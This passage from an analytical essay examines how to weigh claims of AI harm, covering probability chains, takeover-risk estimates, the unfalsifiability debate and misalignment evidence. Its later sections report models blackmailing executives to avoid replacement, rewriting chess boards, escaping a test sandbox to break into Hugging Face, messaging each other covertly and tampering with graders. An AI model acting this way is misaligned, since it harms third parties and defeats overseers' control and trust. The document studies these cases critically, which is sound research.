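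Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of how much models help experienced biologists in a laboratory. METR explains in its post why such a trial would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ so much that chance could easily put the best ones in the same group. Researchers studying how much a model helps with new research would also have to define success for something nobody has done before.

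One solution is to compare each expert with themselves. Everyone does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, and half start with the model. Researchers then need fewer people, because differences in skill largely cancel out. But people who start with the model may learn something from it and use it in the second task, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

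The trials with novices are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst frontier models could do, because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. No one has yet published a repeat of their trial with models from 2026. Reflection, the developer of Beam, reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

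## Estimating a path to harm from its steps

A trial usually covers only a few of the steps on a path to harm. Participants in the laboratory trial, for example, didn't have to obtain materials, avoid the police or release anything. To get from a trial's result to the chance of an attack, someone has to list the other steps, estimate how likely an actor is to complete each one, and combine the estimates. It is easy to do this in a way that makes a harm look far more or less likely than it is.

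### How the steps combine

If every step is required, the chance of completing the path is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second for someone who has completed the first, and so on. For three steps, A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The terms containing "given" are conditional probabilities. The formula is always correct, so any mistake comes from the list of steps or the numbers.

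In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses this arithmetic to reassure readers. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success, and Olvera argues that the odds will stay extremely low even if a language model helps with some of the steps.

If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8%. Suppose a model raises three of the steps to 90% and leaves the other four at 50%. The chance of completing all seven is then 4.6%. The attack is still unlikely, but it is almost six times as likely as before, so people on opposite sides of the debate can each cite a true statement that supports their view.

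Which of the two matters more depends on how many people try. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. In this example, that chance rises from about 15% without the model to 61% with it.

These numbers are invented, and Olvera's stronger argument is that most of the difficult steps are physical, and someone working in secret cannot call a technician when a machine breaks. The whole path can never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If only one actor in a thousand can complete a step and the model doesn't help with it, the chance of completing the whole path stays at 0.1% or less, even with perfect help on every other step. Because the number of steps alone proves very little, someone who wants to argue that a model adds little risk should identify the hardest step and give evidence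 that the model doesn't help with it.

The estimate also depends on how many tries an actor gets at each step. Someone with a 50% chance per try and enough time and materials for three independent tries has an 87.5% chance of completing the step. Over seven such steps, the chance of completing all of them is 39%, compared with 0.8% for someone who gets one try at each. Olvera allows for this by making an exception for actors with very substantial resources, but an estimate should include the assumed number of tries.

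### Why added detail makes a story feel likelier

Most people judge a harm claim by imagining how the harm would happen, without multiplying the probabilities of the steps. This tends to produce estimates that are too high. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported this tendency among 115 people, most of them professional analysts, whom they questioned at a forecasting conference in 1982.

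One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

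Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people make it because a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. People naturally ask how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and their answer raises their estimate of the two happening together.

Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In a replication with 1,032 people, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found this effect for Linda but not for a second fictional person, so the effect may depend on the story.

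Scenarios of AI misuse often encourage this error. A story in which an angry student downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and finds a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders is more vivid but less likely than "someone uses a model to make a virus". Reassuring stories can have the same flaw. "The supplier would notice the order and tell the police, who would arrest the student in time" also depends on every step happening.

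Asking about numbers of people instead of percentages reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because the first group includes the second. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake. An evaluator can apply this to a path to harm by imagining 1,000 people starting out and estimating how many are left after each step.

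### The multiple-stage fallacy

Writing out the steps guards against the conjunction fallacy, but it can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes his explanation. People treat steps as required when there are other ways to reach the outcome. They don't raise their estimates for later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so dividing an event into enough steps can make it look improbable.

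Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump did win. Someone who had watched him win the early contests would have become much more confident about the later ones, and it is hard to fully imagine that change of mind in advance.

Treating alternatives as requirements can by itself make an estimate much too low. An attacker might get into a company's network by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in its software. If each method works 30% of the time, independently of the other, an attacker who tries both gets in 51% of the time. Someone who listed both methods as required steps would calculate 9%.

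The error from not updating can be far larger. Suppose one actor in ten is capable and completes each of seven steps 90% of the time, while everyone else completes each step 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 18%, and multiplying seven of these averages gives 0.0006%. But the capable actors complete the whole path 48% of the time and make up a tenth of the total, so the true success rate for the whole path is 4.8%, almost 8,000 times higher.

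The average success rate is correct only for the first step. Half of the actors who complete that step are capable, so the success rate at the second step is 50%. Of those who complete both steps, 90% are capable, so the rate at the third step is 82%. The rate rises to 89% at the fourth step and then levels off just below 90%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct overall probability of 4.8%.

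The laboratory trial shows a milder version of this pattern. In the group with only the internet, 18% of people assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, about 2% would have managed both. But 6.6% completed both and also grew cells. That is only five people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but we should expect a gap in this direction if some people are better at laboratory work than others.

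Differences between actors also affect how much repeated attempts help. If 20 people from the imaginary population each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. If one person chosen at random tries 20 times, the chance of any success is only about 10%, because that person is probably not one of the capable ones and will keep failing.

They also make a model's effect harder to see in a trial of a single step. If a model raised the share of capable actors from one in ten to two in ten, the chance of completing the whole path would double, but the average success rate at a step would rise from 18% to 26%, which a small trial could easily miss.

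Kaufman defends estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of only one route with a realistic chance of success. He admitted that his first version had included so many categories of "other" problems that they alone made failure 75% likely. But he argued that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and he says this works much better than guessing the total.

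The success of sales forecasts is a fair defence of the method, but it is weak evidence that the method works when the inputs are guesses. Businesses can count how many people drop out at each stage, while nobody has such counts for biological attacks.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

Both errors come up in the debate over a well-known estimate of the risk that people will lose control of AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered whether AI systems with badly chosen objectives might take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones were true. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave his own rough probabilities for the same premises.

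| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best people at tasks that confer it | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
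| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith described his 5% estimate as unstable. Pessimistic and optimistic figures for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

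He knew that a detailed story could carry him away. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. Writing out the premises and multiplying their probabilities protects well against the conjunction fallacy, because every added detail lowers the overall probability.

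Soares thought this protection had gone too far. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each premise, their answers tend towards 50%. Six such answers multiply to less than 2%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. Soares's own estimate also varied with the number of premises. It was 69% with six and 77% with a three-premise version of the argument.

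Soares's deeper objection is to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires six things to happen and humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks survival requires several things to go right, so the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures could cause catastrophe. For example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying cautious-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives only a 22.5% chance of survival.

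That would make catastrophe 77.5% likely, while Carlsmith's equally cautious-sounding figures make it 5% likely. Neither set of numbers looks absurd on its own, but they can't both be right. Anyone estimating a path to harm can run the same check by also listing what would have to go right to avoid the harm. If the probabilities of harm and of avoiding it don't add up to about 100%, some of the "required" steps are optional or some of the numbers are wrong.

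Carlsmith had tried to check his result by restating the argument in terms of survival, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this was the same calculation inverted. Survival still required only one premise to fail, so the check could not have revealed the problem.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure is a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen by a route that breaks one of his premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. But he doubts that such routes make up more than half of the risk, because almost any scenario in which AI permanently takes power from humanity has to include enormous damage and a complete loss of control. This seems right. Even if the missing routes doubled his estimate, it would reach only 10%, far below Soares's figure.

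Correlation between the premises is a more serious problem for the estimate. Systems able to cause $1 trillion of damage despite people's efforts to stop them may well be able to do far worse, so the fifth premise should be more likely if the fourth is true. Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering revising his figure for the fifth premise for this reason.

The first premise raises a similar problem as AI improves. Someone who now considers it certain could replace Carlsmith's 65% with 100%, which would raise the total to 8% but leave the later premises unchanged. When Carlsmith explained his 40% for the third premise, he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, so that 40% should probably rise too.

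His general defence of dividing up an argument is that some events require many things to happen. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, for example, shouldn't get a high probability. Combining the steps into one or two premises would only hide such requirements. He thinks the steps should match how the event would really come about, and that a shared cause should be its own step. For Trump's nomination, that step might have been whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

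The table also shows that most of the gap between the two men's totals comes from the third and fifth premises. Putting Soares's figures for just those two into Carlsmith's calculation raises the total from 5% to 27%. If they had compared only their totals, they would not have known whether they disagreed about how hard it is to build safe systems, whether society would respond in time, or when the technology will arrive. Breaking down an estimate is therefore useful even if nobody trusts the total.

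### Risk models that use test scores

Carlsmith's inputs were his own judgements. Some researchers are trying to connect such inputs to data, especially for cyberattacks, where more data exist. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as setting out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. The paper stresses that a model's test scores are inputs to such an estimate, but that most published attempts stop at the scores.

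Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack. To estimate the chance of success, they multiply the probabilities of the steps an attack requires and combine alternative routes separately, as in the example of getting into a company's network.

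Most capability tests help estimate only the middle term, the chance of success. A model could also increase the number of attempts, for example by making attacks cheaper. If it doubled both, expected harm would quadruple, and an estimate based only on the chance of success would miss two-thirds of the increase.

The inputs vary greatly in quality. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of individuals in the United States and figures for spending on security. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Apart from the results of AISI's 32-step exercise, most of the other inputs are the authors' own assumptions, including how much AI increases the number of attacks and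 how far restricting access would reduce them.

Anterola and colleagues calculate that harmful use of a model like Mythos Preview would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year if anyone could use the model. Varying only the starting estimate within its plausible range gives results from about $13 billion to $133 billion. All of these figures are above the $1 billion benchmark, which comes from American state laws, but in those laws it refers to the damage from a single incident rather than a year's total. Anterola and colleagues call their numbers illustrative, and too many of the inputs are guesses to treat the results as more than that.

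Their model also leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack and uses the same probabilities for attackers of different skill levels. As the example of the ten actors shows, this can make a long chain look much less likely than it is.

One way to include correlation is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors in a scenario that specifies how the probability of each depends on others. In the ten-actor example, the network would include whether the actor is capable, and the chance of completing every step would depend on that. Simulating the scenario thousands of times then gives a range of outcomes as well as an average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds networks like this for cyberattacks. It starts from the risk without AI and adjusts the steps according to models' scores on two sets of hacking tasks.

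Someone still has to judge what a benchmark score implies about the probability of a step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a pilot study in which experts used benchmark scores to estimate the chance that someone would succeed in creating malicious software. The work on Bayesian networks also used language models to make estimates and compared these with people's estimates. According to Anterola and colleagues, human experts validated the estimates for only one of its scenarios, an attack on a small or medium-sized business.

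These models improve on a bare capability argument because they assign a number to every inference, so a critic can challenge one number and see how much the total changes. But the conversion from scores to real attacks remains a matter of opinion, however precise the result, until somebody compares it with what attackers achieve. Touzet and colleagues list this comparison as future work.

### What 77 forecasters expected

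Because experts' judgement supplies so many of the inputs, its accuracy matters. The Forecasting Research Institute tested it on one step by asking 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in advance. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Models and internet |
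|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know most about the work, were furthest from the result. A risk model that used their estimate of 40% for this step would have given a total almost eight times as high as one that used the actual result. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that specialists are generally worse at such predictions, but better evidence that a specialist's estimate for a step needs checking. Experienced people may forget how difficult the work was at first.

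The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. A major outbreak meant one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had expected more than a quarter of the group with models to succeed. Such a small change is still reasonable if they thought most of the risk came from elsewhere, such as laboratory accidents and trained scientists.

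Their answers about future trials fit that explanation. The institute asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial found 25% of people succeeding with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If all of the risk had depended on novices' laboratory skill, the estimate should have risen fivefold. The smaller rise is what we would get if about a third of the risk grew in proportion to that skill and the rest stayed the same.

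When the forecasters imagined 50% of people succeeding, a tenfold improvement, their median rose to 1.3%, which also implies a share of a little over a third. They didn't necessarily reason this way, and a trial with such a result would also suggest that models had become more useful to experts. Still, their answers are consistent with one another, and they depend heavily on a judgement the trial could not test, about how much of the danger comes from novices.

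The forecasters expected 7% of people with models to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how often bad advice had held participants back and how many of those mistakes newer models avoid.

We can't check the outbreak estimates in a comparable way. At 0.2% a year, we would expect one major outbreak every 500 years, and at 0.7%, one about every 140 years. If 2028 passes without one, we still won't know which estimate is better.

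## Claims about future systems that no example can yet settle

Some claims of harm are about AI systems that nobody has built, so they can't be tested with trials or reported cases. The most disputed is that AI systems will act against their operators as they become more capable. That could mean breaking a rule to finish a task or taking control away from humanity, and people on both sides often switch between the two meanings.

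### What the chess argument supports

People who fear AI far more capable than humans argue that such a system would defeat us if it worked against us, and that our inability to describe how should not reassure us. They reason as one would about an amateur playing a chess champion. The amateur should expect to lose, even without being able to name the winning move, because an amateur who could predict the champion's moves would be as good as the champion.

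The lack of an exact sequence of events leading to harm does not prove that an AI is safe. Any specific story about AI taking over is almost certainly wrong somewhere, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. Refuting one such story barely weakens the general claim, which covers every other way a takeover could happen. Few people write these stories, perhaps because a vague one sounds empty and a detailed one will contain a mistake that a specialist recognises.

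But the amateur has grounds for expecting to lose that the AI argument lacks. Chess ratings are based on the results of many games, and under the usual formula a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect about 1% of the possible score. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a more capable machine. We also know the champion is trying to win, whereas people disagree about whether an AI system would work against its operators. And the amateur would probably win if the champion had to start with only a king and a few pawns. Operators can handicap an AI system too, by limiting its access and watching what it does, although a capable enough system might get around these measures.

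That leaves a conditional claim. If a system is much more capable than people, works against them and faces few restrictions, people should expect to lose. The claim is useful, but it doesn't show how likely those conditions are.

General arguments also give little guidance about what to do. "AI will change the world enormously, so it matters how people develop it" is probably true, but someone who accepts it might worry about autonomous weapons, surveillance or unemployment. A prediction of extinction needs more support than proof that AI will matter a great deal. A critic who refutes one takeover story has not shown that there is nothing to fear.

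### The charge of unfalsifiability

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that AI systems trained with methods like today's will end up with preferences that nobody chose, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

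Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training works should also predict something about existing models, and that one that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is in practice impossible to refute. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligent machine.

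Barnett and colleagues think current models count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use these models every day, in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a model's friendliness as weak evidence, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

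The analogy is weaker than it looks, because cookies from a colleague are good evidence of generosity partly when nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to produce generous behavior. Developers have done something like this to their models, so a model might behave in a friendly way even if training changed only its behavior.

Still, weak evidence is not the same as no evidence, and the rules of probability limit how one-sided anyone can be. Suppose someone is 50% confident that advanced AI will turn on its operators. They think there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in the next year, and that an incident would raise their confidence to 70%. A quiet year must then lower it to 45%, because the two possible outcomes have to average out to what they believe now:

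0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%

Someone who is 50% confident that a future system could cause harm can consistently become much more confident after an incident and only slightly less confident after a year without one. But if a year without an incident would leave their confidence at exactly 50%, an incident should not change it either, because their argument then fits both outcomes equally well and predicts neither.

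Yudkowsky and Soares do cite six observations in an online appendix to their book, including models that cheated on programming tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in tests. They describe these as just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. If the theory does predict them, all the conversations without such behavior must count at least slightly against it.

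Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviours on the list are human rather than alien, and therefore support the opposite theory. This answer has the same fault they criticise in the book, because people cheat, flatter, blackmail and kill, so a theory of "human drives" would fit almost anything a model might do. A familiar motive also doesn't make blackmail less harmful to the victim.

Barnett and colleagues make a more substantial argument about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts all of a model's parameters directly. They think this makes training more like an upbringing. For example, someone who grows up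 where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. If they are right, what developers reward should be a good guide to how their models behave, and researchers can check whether it is.

The two sides also disagree about whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI systems would be like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. They argue that developers could find and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when models became far more controllable.

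Defenders of the book reply that fixing weak models does not show the same fixes would work on a system able to defeat them. Gradual progress would help only if serious problems appeared early and developers dealt with them properly. We can also observe now whether developers do this.

A claim we cannot test today may still be true, but it deserves more suspicion when someone holds it with great confidence and hardly any available observation would change their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how developers train it. Unfalsifiability is a much stronger objection to that degree of confidence than to the view that the danger is real.

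### Asking for predictions about present systems

Anyone who makes a claim about future AI can already say what their argument predicts for present systems and what could happen in the next year or two that would lower their confidence. As with any harm claim, these answers are most useful when given before the results are known.

The claim that AI will act against its operators combines several ideas, and they predict different things.

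| Idea | What it predicts for present models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards results also teaches models to cheat | Cheating grows more common during training, especially when the honest route fails | Cheating grows rarer as models improve, even on tasks they cannot solve honestly |
| Access and resources help with almost any goal | Models with long, hard tasks seek access that nobody gave them | Capable models stay within their limits even when crossing them would help |
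| Models will hide lasting goals of their own | Models deceive the people overseeing them, for the same purpose across unrelated tasks | Methods that catch hidden goals planted on purpose find none in ordinary models |

Sceptics should answer the same questions. Someone who dismisses every experiment as artificial and every real incident as minor has a view that is just as hard to refute. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating. Their position would be more informative if they named a result, such as a certain rate of unprompted deception, that would lead them to take the book's thesis more seriously.

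### What staged demonstrations show

Researchers can test some of these predictions by building a situation in which a model has a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (published June 2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the main blackmail scenario, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It then read emails revealing that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair.

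Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. This comparison matters more than the high percentages because it shows that the models were responding to the threat, the conflict or both, rather than using compromising information whenever they found it.

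The 96% is the blackmail rate in one scenario, which the researchers wrote to make blackmail the obvious move, not the chance that Claude will blackmail a customer. In a further version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This could mean that tests understate the harm models would do in real situations, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and whatever led it to one conclusion may also have affected what it did next.

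In 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure outside its assigned task while working on hacking problems. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and instructions of Codex, its programming product, instead of the lighter instructions used in research.

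How reassuring a hundredfold reduction is depends on the original rate. If models attacked the infrastructure in half of all attempts, they would still do so in one of every 200 after the reduction. If they attacked it in 1% of attempts, the rate would fall to one in 10,000. The result also suggests that the same model can be much more likely to misbehave in one product than in another.

### The comparison with talking apes

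*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether models "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, take the danger seriously and want better evidence about it.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without working out how often an ape would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and tallied the results. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, begging repeatedly for an orange. Funding for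 such research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Many of the most quoted findings are anecdotes. Researchers often lack a comparison group or a clear account of what would count as scheming, and they use words like "want" and "pretend" to describe what models do. Many of them also belong to a small community that expects dangerous AI, just as the ape researchers expected to find language.

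Some of Summerfield and colleagues' examples are convincing. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, found that the models did so, and warned governments about models that hide their abilities. The result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of maths problems no matter what and to shut itself down. If it keeps working, the researchers report that it resisted being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a harmless story, such as one in which a model has to recommend one dessert despite information that another is better. If the model's behaviour is just as inconsistent with the desserts, the alarming part of the original result came from the story.

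They make a similar objection to the blackmail study. According to the study's supplementary material, the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. They think the model may have been like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance tells us little about what the actor would do off stage.

One reply is that researchers often present these experiments only as proof that a behaviour is possible. In one experiment, a model traded on inside information and then hid it. The researchers wrote that they had a single example and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. Summerfield and colleagues welcome such caveats, but point out that other people tend to drop them when citing the work.

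The comparison with actors is also less reassuring for an agent than for a chatbot, because a model with access to a real email account would send a real threat, whatever role it was playing. The blackmail study does not show whether ordinary use could set off the same behaviour, which matters more for a harm claim than whether the model "really" wants anything.

Counting how often a behaviour occurs can also strengthen a claim. Summerfield and colleagues object that one study of models playing chess against a powerful program counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, when they might have been bad moves. But the critics accept its main finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek-R1 tried this in 8% of games.

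### The break-in at Hugging Face

Part of this criticism does not apply to the July 2026 incident, because nobody wrote a scenario to provoke it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

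The models were working on a set of 898 problems in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Instead of solving the problems as intended, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers, and used exposed passwords and further flaws to break into its systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Both companies found evidence of it on their own systems, so there is little doubt that it happened. The explanation of why the models did it depends much more on OpenAI's reading of its own records.

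Those records are good evidence that training had taught the models to cheat. OpenAI searched millions of training and test runs and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, a model was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The automated grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Terrace had made a similar systematic count of Nim's signs, but OpenAI's supported the suspicion it was testing.

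The models were also most likely to act outside their permitted limits when legitimate methods failed. For 198 of the 898 problems, no model had ever found a solution, and some of these may be impossible. The models had improvised a message board to share information, and 93% of the problems they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved problem was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Models that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to probe the limits of their environment.

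OpenAI had not told the models to leave the test environment, but they got into another company's computers while pursuing a narrow goal. This supports the argument that a system will seek access and resources because they help with whatever it is trying to do. It also shows that the hacking skills models display in tests can work against real, defended systems.

The incident is much weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own and hide them from people. OpenAI says everything suggests that the models were trying to get the test answers. They sometimes tampered with their records to fool the automated graders, but they described these plans openly in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. That finding relies partly on the written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues note that it is contested how faithfully such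 reasoning reflects what drives a model's behaviour. In one study they discuss, models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it in their reasoning.

The incident also doesn't show how often ordinary users should expect something like this. The models had an unusually long time to work, their task involved breaking into things, and they had none of the instructions or checks that OpenAI uses in its products. At Hugging Face, the models were both dangerous and misaligned (behaving in ways their developers did not intend), but CSIS points out that a model can be one without the other. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned, while one that breaks a trivial rule in order to be helpful is misaligned but not dangerous.

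The incident gives some support to both sides of the argument over *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barnett and colleagues had named cheating as a plausible risk because it had precedents. The incident also fits their view that models turn out as developers train them, since the developers had been rewarding cheating. But the developers had done so unintentionally, which makes that view less comforting than Barnett and colleagues made it sound. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the models ended up doing something their developers neither wanted nor predicted. The incident does not test their claim that people will get only one try with a superintelligent system, because everyone survived and OpenAI could correct its mistakes.

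The weeks before the break-in are a better test of whether developers deal with problems that appear early. In May, models in training began leaving notes for one another in shared software, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which models were doing the same thing, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline after the models' activity crashed it, then fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the models had found another way to exchange messages, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

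The warning signs appeared gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expected, but the first fixes didn't work. OpenAI has since promised closer monitoring, stronger isolation and changes to training. If similar incidents become rarer while models become more capable, that will be evidence that learning from mistakes works, but if they continue despite serious attempts to prevent them, that will be evidence against it.

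Unauthorised access alone does not prove that a model has turned against its operators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the targets were real because of a configuration mistake. A model that believed what it was told would have had no reason to think it was doing harm. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had to break out of their environment before they could reach anyone.

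The search for these cases also shows how easily a company can miss them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of those more closely, and the search found no other incidents of similar severity.

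### When risk is low because ability is limited

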